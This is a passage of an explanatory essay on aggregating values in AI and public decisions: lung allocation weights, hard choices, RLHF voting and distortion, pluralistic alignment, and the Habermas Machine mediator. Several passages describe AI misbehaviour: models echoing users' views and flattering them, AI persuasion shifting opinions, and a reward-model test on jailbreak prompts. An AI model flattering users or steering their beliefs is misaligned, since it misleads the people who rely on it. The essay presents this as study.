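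When the two rules ranked different proposals first, people who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the highest sum in 37. With charts, people chose the proposal with the highest product in 67 to 76 per cent of answers. One chart showed each proposal's sum as an area, which should have made the sum more attractive, but most people who saw it still preferred the product. The product also did better than a rule that looks only at the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality.

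The results without charts are weaker than they look. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people who saw only numbers picked it 42 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. Asking for a "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a plan that gave every group something. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, also preferred the product, but in several conditions it did no better than chance when both rules agreed.

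The choice of rule often makes no difference. When Moore and colleagues generated benefits at random, the two rules selected different proposals about 17 per cent of the time, and in one existing set of 12,600 moral dilemmas they gave different results only 89 times. But people who build these systems may not notice they have chosen a rule. Moore and colleagues point out that Sorensen and colleagues, whose model lists the values bearing on a situation, used a sum to combine those values without considering what that choice implies.

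The experiments concern benefits to different groups, and Moore and colleagues warn that the same mathematics may rest on different assumptions when one person weighs several values. A plan that scores almost nothing for green space is not unfair to green space. The council might still prefer to multiply the scores because it wants at least a little of everything, but that would be its own value judgement, which a popular answer about fairness between groups would not settle.

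### The American lung score

Since March 2023, the United States has ranked patients for donated lungs with a weighted sum called the Composite Allocation Score. Under the earlier rules, suitable patients within 250 miles of the donor hospital came before patients further away. People also worried that patients were less likely to get a transplant if they had blood type O, were short or had immune systems that reject many donors.

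The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, wanted to know which factors had mattered most in practice under the old system. UNOS, which ran the network, says analysts used thousands of past rankings to model the preferences built into the old rules. According to a presentation from Optum Health Education (2022), the distance between donor and patient had carried 81 per cent of the weight.

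The OPTN then held a public consultation from August to October 2020 on what the system should value. Participants compared goals two at a time, and analysts turned their answers into weights. Access for patients under 18 came first overall and efficient placement of organs came last, but the weights varied between groups of participants, and people within each group disagreed a fair amount (OPTN 2020). The OPTN's lung committee received these results and prepared to repeat its own version of the exercise. The agenda for its 21 October meeting included an item called "Exchange Rates" (OPTN 2020).

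The committee's own answers, in OPTN (2021), differ considerably from the weights in the score. The last column shows the weights after a later revision, as listed in the *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

| Goal | Committee's exercise (%) | Score in 2023 (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list (1 year) | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
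| Survival after transplant (5 years) | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Help for patients who are hard to match | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access for patients under 18 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Priority for past living donors | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficient placement | 6 | 10 | 15.0 |

In the exercise, the committee members gave survival on the waiting list more than twice the weight of survival after a transplant. The score gave the two equal weight, and it gave children a third less weight than the members had. Before settling the weights, the committee asked for simulations of several alternatives, including one in which efficient placement counted for 40 per cent. Valapour et al. modelled how different weights for urgency, survival after surgery and placement might affect deaths on the waiting list, survival and transplant programmes. Some members may have changed their minds when they saw the likely effects of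 their first answers.

That would have been reasonable, because it is hard to say in the abstract how important a goal is. "Efficient placement" might mean saving an hour's drive or a flight across the country, and a person cannot weigh it against a child's access to lungs without knowing which. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises a related doubt about inferring people's overall decision rules from their answers to small, separate questions. This method can go wrong when the importance of one feature depends on another. For example, someone might want a child to come before an adult who can wait, but not before an adult who will die this week.

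The later revision raised the weight on efficient placement, the goal that participants in the public exercise had ranked last, from 10 per cent to 15. It reduced all the other weights by the same proportion, so the exchange rates between the other goals did not change, and only their rates against placement did. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* also describes replacing the separate scales for travel and proximity with one scale based on the distance between hospitals.

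The official weights run to four decimal places, such as 18.8889 for patients under 18. The extra digits came from the proportional cut, not from anyone's exact view of what a child's claim is worth. But a patient can use the weights to work out that being under 18 earns four-fifths as many points as the maximum for urgency, and object if she thinks that is too many. British liver patients have asked for this kind of explanation of their own scores.

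The committee had to choose a rule that could rank patients within hours of a donor's death. It did not need to believe that its weights were the only correct ones, and publishing them did not make them correct. Other weights might have been just as reasonable, but a patient cannot tell from her place in the ranking whether any of them would have given her the same place.

### Many weightings and a unanimous vote

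Wang thinks AI systems that choose by optimising generally have this problem. They cannot recognise a hard choice, because a weighted sum allows only a winner or a tie. Checking whether both options are on the Pareto frontier does not identify hard choices either. Wang imagines a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier if cake counts as a separate objective, yet nobody would find the choice hard. Two options on the frontier might also be equally good. A shopper could be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although each bundle has more of one fruit.

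A system cannot identify hard choices from its uncertainty alone. A model that gives two options a 50 per cent chance each may rate them equally, or may lack information about them. Wang accepts that a large language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but he thinks it is then playing the part of a decision-maker without having its own objectives to weigh. This view is debatable, and it matters less as people connect these models to tools that let them act.

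Wang's claim is also about how people now build systems, not about what mathematics allows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) presents a formal model in which a person may have no preference between two options, and the machine receives a list of payoffs instead of one number. It criticises developers for making people choose between options they find incomparable.

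Wang's own proposal is an ensemble, a group of models whose rankings are combined. Each model adds up the objectives using slightly different weights, which represent one reasonable way of trading them off. If all the models rank the same option first, so does the system. If they all score the options equally, the system treats them as equal. If they disagree, the system reports a hard choice. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

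Suppose the council thinks any weight on shelter between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable, and its software contains five models.

| Weight on shelter | Plan A (9, 2) | Plan B (5, 6) | Improved A (9.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 5.60 | 4.88 |
| 0.45 | 5.15 | 5.55 | 5.24 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.60 |
| 0.55 | 5.85 | 5.45 | 5.96 |
| 0.60 | 6.20 | 5.40 | 6.32 |

Two models rank B higher, two rank A higher and one ranks them equally, so the software reports a hard choice. The architect then finds room for another flat, which raises A's shelter score to 9.2. All five models rank the improved plan above the old A, but two still rank B above it. The choice therefore remains hard, as it would if A and B were incommensurable. If they were equally good, even this small improvement would have settled it. A large enough improvement would settle the choice, as a large garden and a café did for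 the clinic.

The answer depends on the range of weights, and so on who chose it. If the council had accepted only weights from 0.52 to 0.60, A would have won under every accepted weight from the start. If it had accepted every weight from 0 to 1, the choice between almost any two plans on the frontier would have counted as hard. The council has replaced one disputed number with two, the ends of the range, although a range may be easier to agree on than an exact weight.

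Although the models use different weights, they all add the scores. All of them rank the in-between plan D below both A and B, so the software would report no difficulty in rejecting it. A model that multiplied the scores instead would rank D above A, by 22.75 to 18. A council that was unsure how to combine its values, as well as how to weight them, would need a jury of models that also combine scores in different ways.

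The software also can't determine why the models give different results. Wang says that his weights are all permissible, whereas a more familiar method, robust optimisation, assumes that one correct set of weights exists and that nobody knows it. The table would look the same whether all the weights were permissible, 0.57 were the correct weight and the council had not yet worked that out, or "more important than" were vague, as Broome believes. A person has to decide what the range of weights means before the software runs.

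### Asking people when a choice is hard

Chang's Parity Framework starts from a similar complaint, that most AI systems leave no room for parity. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that better, worse and equal may be enough for comparing lengths and weights, but not values. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognise when options are on a par and ask for human input. She thinks that tossing a coin is the wrong response. If the options were equal or could not be compared, nobody would have a reason based on their merits to object to a coin toss, but she does not think this is true of a hard choice about how to live or whom to hire.

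People can commit to an option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it, or drift into one without committing, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a summary of a talk Chang gave in February 2025. Chang says a machine might predict what people would commit to, but the prediction cannot replace the commitment. If the machine acted on its prediction, its values would diverge from theirs.

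Chang also objects to proxies, such as how closely an applicant's CV resembles those of existing staff. She thinks software should work with judgements about what is valuable instead. She expects such systems to be small, each covering one kind of problem.

In the council's case, the software would report that A and B are on a par and explain that A offers more shelter and B more green space. The councillors would debate the plans and might commit the town to putting shelter first. The software would then adjust how it compares later plans. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a similar version for recruitment, in which a hiring committee's answers shape both the appointment and the algorithm. Chang's team is also designing an app to take individuals through their own hard choices.

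Wang objects that Chang does not say which kinds of AI she means, and that she overlooks that language models can already describe a choice as hard. He says she does not explain why AI must recognise hard choices when people have relied for decades on ordinary software that cannot. He adds that waiting for a human would defeat the purpose of a driverless car. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons people have for choosing, but Wang thinks no existing machine responds to reasons. He also thinks tossing a coin is perfectly acceptable for some hard choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

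Wang's complaint that Chang offers nothing constructive is a fairer criticism of *Human in the Loop!* than of the Oxford project, which is trying to build something. His point about speed is stronger, but it does not apply to every public use. A council takes months over a building and its members meet anyway, so a warning that two plans are on a par would add very little delay. Doctors offering a lung at three in the morning cannot call a committee, but people can debate the hard choice beforehand, when they set the weights, as the OPTN's committee did.

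The commentator Stephen Downes objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. They do, but a system can weigh many considerations and still always end up with a winner or a tie. Downes also asks which human values Chang has in mind, and this is harder for her to answer. Someone has to judge whether a garden is restful or a flat is a decent home, and residents will not all agree.

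It is also harder to say what commitment means for a town than for one person. If the council votes eight to seven for shelter, the town may not have committed itself to shelter, yet the software might favour shelter at the next site over local residents' objections. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, accepts that AI can help people create new reasons when options are on a par. But he argues that if the values of the options do not settle the rational choice without AI, they do not settle it with AI's help either.

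Neither proposal is a tested system. Wang calls his ensemble a conceptual exploration, leaves the question of its feasibility to others and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes Chang's project as a one-year initiative that uses simplified "toy" models. Testing either proposal would be difficult because researchers would need choices they already knew to be hard. Wang points out that people's answers rarely show whether they find options incommensurable, find them equal or don't know enough about them. For example, a councillor who ticks "can't decide" may be torn between two good plans or may not have read the papers on them.

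## Whose values survive when a model learns from many people's ratings?

The American lung committee chose its weights and published them. When developers train a language model on people's ratings, nobody writes down a weight for any value or group of people, but the way the training combines the ratings still affects whose preferences shape the finished model.

### From ratings to a reward model

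Suppose the council wants a chatbot that can discuss the empty site with residents, who often ask what the town should build there. Developers would start with a base model, which has learned to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. They would then probably use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The base model writes several answers to each question.
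2. Raters look at two answers at a time and pick the one they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They adjust the scores until the gaps between them match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
4. The chatbot practises answering questions. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

The third step usually uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a rater picks A is e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*). Suppose A recommends the clinic, B recommends the flats, and 80 of 100 raters prefer A. The formula gives 80 per cent when A's score is about 1.39 higher than B's. At this point the reward model still reflects the minority's preference, because it predicts that a fifth of people will choose B.

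The minority can vanish in the fourth step. Without a penalty, the chatbot earns the most reward by giving answer A every time. With a penalty of strength λ, the best strategy is to multiply the base model's odds of giving A rather than B by 4^(1/λ). If the base model gave the two answers equally often, the results would be:

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Odds of A to B | Share of B answers |
|---|---|---|
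| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 0.0001% |

If the penalty is weak, almost nobody who asks the chatbot will hear the case for flats. The range of arguments would narrow in the same way for every other council that used the model.

The formula also treats all the ratings as if they came from one person who wavers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person a "mythical user". A hundred people who each pick A four times out of five produce the same data as 80 people who always pick A and 20 who always pick B. A chatbot that always gives A suits the hundred waverers fairly well, but it fails the 20 who prefer B every time.

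### An accidental voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's data. It might be a rater's income, the instructions she received or which of her values she had in mind. They prove that if every pair of answers comes up equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three answers, a voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none.

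Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60 per cent of raters put A first. If the developers had left out C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The scores that best fit these ratings are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply that only 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when in fact 60 per cent do. One score per answer cannot reproduce all three pairwise results, so the reward model gets each somewhat wrong.

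B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of raters rank A last. The Borda count has protected that minority here. But B won only because C, which nobody wanted, was among the options. This dependence on a third option is one of the faults in voting methods that Arrow's theorem covers, and here the developers control it by choosing which answers people compare.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 per cent pretended to like B least, A would get 1.2 points, C 1.0 and B 0.8. An organised residents' association could do this more easily than a scattered group of tenants.

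Pairwise choices also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If mentioning the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 users by wasting their time and gives 20 units to each of the other 20, the group gains 320 units overall. But the ratings go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

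More ratings would not fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from such comparisons which answer has the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also prove that if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, as random slips of attention might, the reward model will normally rank the answers by average benefit. The grant is different because the hidden fact, family income, matters far more for one answer than for the other. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help the poorer students, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

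### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average benefit a training method can lose in this way. They divide the best average benefit that any permitted chatbot could give people by the average benefit from the chatbot the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average benefit, and a distortion of 3 means people might get only a third of it.

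The bounds depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. Benefits range from 0 to 1. When β is 5, someone choosing between an answer worth 1 to her and an answer worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time.

Suppose one answer describes a little-known hardship fund. It has a value of 1 for 9 per cent of residents and 0 for the rest, who get 0.04 from each of the other answers. The 9 per cent almost always vote for the fund, while the rest vote against it only about 55 per cent of the time because they have little at stake. The answer therefore wins about half of its comparisons, like every other answer, even though its average benefit is about two and a half times as high. If each resident compares only one pair, no one can pick it out from the data.

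When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 when β is 5. RLHF does worse in some cases, but its distortion never exceeds the square of that bound, about 6.4, if there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from the base model. With the usual limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded if developers pair the answers in certain ways, for example if most comparisons involve an answer that the base model rarely gives. The reward model can then fit those comparisons well but misjudge the answers the chatbot actually chooses between.

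An alternative called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a chatbot whose answers would win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other permitted chatbot. But lower distortion doesn't necessarily help minorities, because distortion measures only the average benefit. A method could score a perfect 1 while a small group got nothing. In the example with three answers, Nash learning without a limit on movement would always give A, which 40 per cent of raters like least. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as a minimal requirement, but even an average requires measuring everyone's benefit on a common scale, which many pluralists would reject.

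### Three forms of pluralism

If the average is the wrong target, developers need a different one. Research on making AI systems reflect many people's values is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could be pluralistic.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term for the political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
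- **Steerable pluralism:** the model can faithfully answer from a particular perspective when someone asks it to, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a single value.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

If 80 per cent of the town prefers the clinic and 20 per cent the flats, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot explains both views to everyone. A steerable one argues for the flats if a user asks for the tenants' point of view. A distributional one recommends the clinic to about 80 per cent of users and the flats to the rest, as the chatbot in the first row of the earlier table does.

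These aims can conflict, and they suit different jobs. The distributional chatbot would help the council test a survey before sending it to real residents. It would be a strange adviser, because a councillor who asked once would hear only one view, chosen by chance. The roadmap recommends Overton pluralism for giving advice, but it needs room for a long answer, so it does not help a system that has to return a single score or label.

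### What happens to the range of answers

The 2024 roadmap included early evidence that base models match the spread of people's survey answers better than the same models do after further training. Researchers have since measured this decline in newer models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. On 15 tasks, they had each copy answer every question 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. A version that reasons before answering kept 38 per cent of the base model's variety, and a version that answers directly kept 34 per cent. The reasoning version kept 22 per cent on PRISM, a dataset they used to test whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics.

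Most of the loss came before the models learned from preferences. The reasoning version lost 62 per cent of the original variety while imitating examples from just two other AI models, and only another 4 per cent while learning from preferences. The direct version lost 38 per cent through imitation and 23 per cent through preferences, some of them from a GPT model rather than people. A better voting rule would therefore have saved only part of the lost variety. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent, but developers mostly rewarded them for things like correct mathematics and working code, so this does not show that learning from human ratings is harmless.

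Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. Nobody can make this correction for a question like what to build on the site, because it has no agreed correct answers.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar drop in another model, Qwen3-14B. When asked the same question ten times, the base version gave 9.3 distinct answers on average and the trained version gave 3.6. The comparison grouped answers by shared wording, so two phrasings of one opinion could count as distinct. Its questions also came from a test of truthfulness, where agreement is often good. Larger models may not solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that larger models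 are less varied than smaller ones after training, although this is not true of base models. It also finds that more training examples reduce variety further.

Variety is only a rough guide to whose views survive, since a model could give ten different arguments for the clinic. A more direct test is whether it can adapt to someone with unusual views. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples to adapt to, often one person's earlier answers, and asked them to predict the next answer. Training models to follow instructions made these predictions significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. The same training did not generally harm the models' ability to use examples on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill. The researchers suspect that it makes models lean so strongly toward certain answers that a few examples cannot shift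 them.

These experiments need both the base and the trained version of a model, so they mostly involve fairly small models that anyone can download. There is some evidence about stronger models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) cites a comparison of 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's.

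### Scoring the disagreement

One remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' method does. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the answer. The method might show, for example, that the Pell Grant answer divides users.

They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. They pooled the ratings without labelling which were which, and trained reward models on them. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of the new method that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and was nearly as good at recognising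 helpful answers (66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2).

When the same version judged answers by their average score instead, it preferred the harmful one 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Information about disagreement helped only when the researchers treated disagreement as a reason for caution. This is sensible for dangerous requests, but for a question about the town's site it could favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes. A council's residents would also be divided much less neatly than the two sets of instructions.

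### Separate models for separate groups

Developers can also train a separate model on each group's ratings. Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, and the models in the other two pairs differed in emotional awareness. The gaps were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

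Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so averaging their ratings into a model of "what conservatives want" still loses the views of many conservatives. Sorting people by their judgments may work better. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) inferred a written profile of each rater's values and grouped raters with similar profiles. These groups predicted people's ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did.

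However, ratings cannot reveal every difference that matters. If the resident who uses a wheelchair ranks the projects as most people do, a method that groups people by their ratings will put her with the majority, and nobody will learn about the kerb.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement when training one model for everybody. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than using the majority's verdict on each answer. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed hardly reduced it. They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, but averaging the ratings, which also hides who disagreed, worked almost as well as keeping them all (a reduction of 0.229, compared with 0.242). Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the strength of people's ratings, which a majority vote throws away. An AI model scored toxicity, so the results also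 depend on what that model rates as toxic.

Someone still has to combine the groups' views if the council needs one answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a system by Feng and colleagues in which models of different communities each respond and another model combines the responses, weighting each community by its share of the population. This can reproduce an 80/20 split, but it gives the 20 per cent no extra weight when they have more at stake.

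*Spectrum Tuning* uses a single model instead. The researchers trained base models on more than 40 sources of varied answers, including many series of answers from the same person. On new multiple-choice tasks, the trained models gave higher probabilities to people's actual answers than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons, so they had become better at estimating how likely each view was. But their top guess at a particular person's answer was correct more often in only 3 comparisons and less often in 2.

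### Choosing the jury

All these methods leave developers to decide how much each person's ratings count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives this decision to the person who uses the system. It trains a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new case. The user then chooses what kinds of raters should fill the seats of an imaginary jury. The software draws suitable raters at random, predicts their verdicts and averages them. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages.

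Suppose the council wants to remove abusive comments from its online consultation, and one comment mocks disabled people. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (abusive), the model predicts that disabled raters would give it a 5 and other raters a 2. A jury of 12 with one disabled member averages 2.25, and a jury of 12 with six disabled members averages 3.5. If the council removes everything above 3, the comment comes down only under the second jury.

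The great advantage is that people can see the choice of jurors and argue about it. A resident can ask why only one juror in twelve was disabled, just as a patient can ask why the lung score gives children the weight it does. The roadmap mentions a similar use, in which an online community gives more jury seats to members who face more harassment, to protect them. The council would still have to justify its jury, and it could choose jurors to get the verdict it wanted.

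The jurors are also only predictions. The raters never see the comment, so they cannot discuss it, change their minds or point out something the model missed. Estimating each rater's views accurately may take a lot of data, and small groups are likely to have supplied the least. The model might predict a plausible rating of the park drawings for a juror who uses a wheelchair, but the prediction would not account for the gravel paths unless similar facts had affected her earlier ratings.

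### Harmful views and flattery

Some views should not survive. If 5 per cent of a town thinks that disabled people should stay at home, a distributional chatbot will tell one user in twenty the same thing. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their roadmap and suggest that developers first rule out unreasonable answers. They also accept that developers may want to stop users from steering a model towards hatred. Treating every position as equally well supported can also make a settled question look open.

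These limits are necessary, but they bring back the original problem, because whoever sets them decides which minorities count. The roadmap's definition of a reasonable answer excludes any opinion that few people hold and nobody can support with evidence, whether it is cruel or ahead of its time. The complaint about the kerb would qualify because anyone can check the pavement, but a small religious group's wish to keep the site undisturbed might not. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that projects can call themselves pluralistic and still lack democratic legitimacy. Developers can ask the public to help set the limits, as Anthropic did in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment, but a majority of the public may also be intolerant.

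Steering carries the opposite risk, that a model will reproduce the user's views too readily. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as treating the model as a "steerable container" for values, with the user in charge. A councillor who tells the chatbot that she loves parks may get an excellent case for the park. If her colleagues do the same for the clinic and the flats, they will all arrive at the meeting more confident, without having heard a good argument against their own projects. Raters may encourage models to echo users in this way if they reward answers that agree with them.

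The risk is smaller when users steer the model towards somebody else's perspective. The councillor who loves parks could ask for the best case that a family on the housing list would make, and the tenants' association could check whether the answer was fair. But a good imitation may still be misleading. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's own values when making its decisions. In one area of work, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. The association would therefore need to check the chatbot's reasons and test it on cases where tenants and other residents would disagree.

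## Do AI-written group statements and summaries keep minority views?

The council can ask the tenants themselves instead of relying on a chatbot to imitate them, but it then has to do something with their answers. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a US public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys led to a widely praised formula but took 20 years.

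Within minutes, a language model can summarise what people wrote or, as a mediator, draft a statement the whole group might accept. In both jobs it can leave out a point that only three residents made.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Suppose five residents use it to discuss the empty site:

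1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving her opinion and her reasons. The residents never talk to one another.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements (32, for example), which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model, a reward model, uses each resident's paragraph to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts, which the residents then rank for themselves.
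5. The residents write critiques of the winning statement.
6. The models draft and rank revised statements in the same way, and the residents choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes for each question.

The experiments used the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the results form a circle, as they did when the council ranked three designs by three values, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect the drafts.

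Here are made-up predicted rankings for the five residents. The second draft recommends the clinic but promises the next free site to families on the housing list.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Clinic | Clinic with housing promise | Flats |
| One | Clinic with housing promise | Clinic | Flats |
| One | Flats | Clinic with housing promise | Clinic |

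The plain clinic statement wins, beating the draft with the promise by three to two and the flats statement by four to one. It does not mention housing, though all five residents ranked the draft with the promise first or second. That draft would have won under a rule based only on the least satisfied resident. Bakker and colleagues tried a rule of this kind in an earlier system in 2022. Tessler and colleagues are wary of rules that measure how strongly people feel, because someone could gain influence by exaggerating.

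The choice of rule matters a good deal in this system. When the developers tested the machine with parts removed, they found that the simulated election did the most to produce statements people endorsed.

### What happened in the experiments

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in groups of up to five. The developers compared the machine's statements with those of people acting as mediators, who took several minutes where the machine took seconds. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and found them more impartial. Just over 56 per cent preferred them, a modest lead given that 50 per cent would mean no difference. Comparing written statements leaves out much of what a facilitator does in a room, such as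 noticing who has stopped speaking.

Participants approved more of the revised statements, which drew on the critiques, than of the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had spent on the revised versions.

To find out whose views a statement reflected, the developers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions by how many people held them. In a group split four to one, the lone dissenter would have about a fifth of the influence on the text. After the critiques, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight, perhaps because people who disagreed with the first statement had more to criticise.

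This is good evidence against the worry that a mediator built to win endorsement will ignore minorities. However, the smallest possible minority in a group of five is 20 per cent. If 2 per cent of the town wanted to keep the site as a wildflower meadow, about nine in ten randomly chosen groups of five would include none of them. A minority can also influence the wording of a statement without influencing the decision. For example, a statement could devote half its length to the housing list and still recommend the clinic.

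Groups were less divided after using the machine than before. In a further experiment with a representative sample of the UK population, different groups moved in the same direction on certain topics. People may have changed their minds because they learned something, or because the statement was well written. Participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and the developers found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in people's beliefs. Still, an AI that drafts statements can change people's opinions as well as record them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

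### Is endorsement the same as deliberation?

Several critics think the machine has the wrong goal. Zaghouani summarises an objection by Volpe (2025), who points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. On Volpe's reading, people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion, but the discussion is not meant to produce more of it. Volpe also argues that deliberation requires people to speak for themselves, which they cannot fully do if they cannot contest how a system represents them.

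Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that when developers choose what the system optimises, which data it learns from and how it combines opinions, they take a view about what deliberation should accomplish. For example, all five residents might endorse the sentence "The site should serve the whole community". A system optimised for endorsement would rate that sentence highly, although it hides the residents' disagreements.

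Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* bases a similar objection on Isaiah Berlin, who thought politics could maintain only "an uneasy equilibrium" between conflicting values. On this view, one of democracy's merits is that the losing side keeps its standing and can try again, while an AI system has to optimise for something, such as consensus.

The objection is convincing if the council treats the machine's statement as its decision, but weaker if the statement is a draft for residents to argue over, which is how Tessler and colleagues think people should use it. They add that "common ground" can include a clear account of disagreement, such as saying that the group agrees the site should be public but is split between a clinic and flats. Human chairs also look for wording that everyone can accept, and they too can produce empty sentences. But the developers trained the machine on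 which statements people preferred, so it will produce honest descriptions of a split only if people tend to endorse them. People may well do so in a group of five that has just written critiques, though this is less certain in a campaign where each side wants to appear to have won.

Zaghouani suggests that the system optimise a score that adds a draft's predicted endorsement, its coverage of the main groups of opinion and its coverage of minority groups, and subtracts a penalty for leaving out important critiques. Each draft would also need a line naming an unresolved conflict. These changes would penalise a vague draft such as "The site should serve the whole community", but the score is a weighted sum, so somebody has to decide how much endorsement to give up to include a minority's view. Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a range for each weight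 before the discussion starts. The proposal is a blueprint, and nobody has yet shown that it produces better statements.

### Participation, equality and quality

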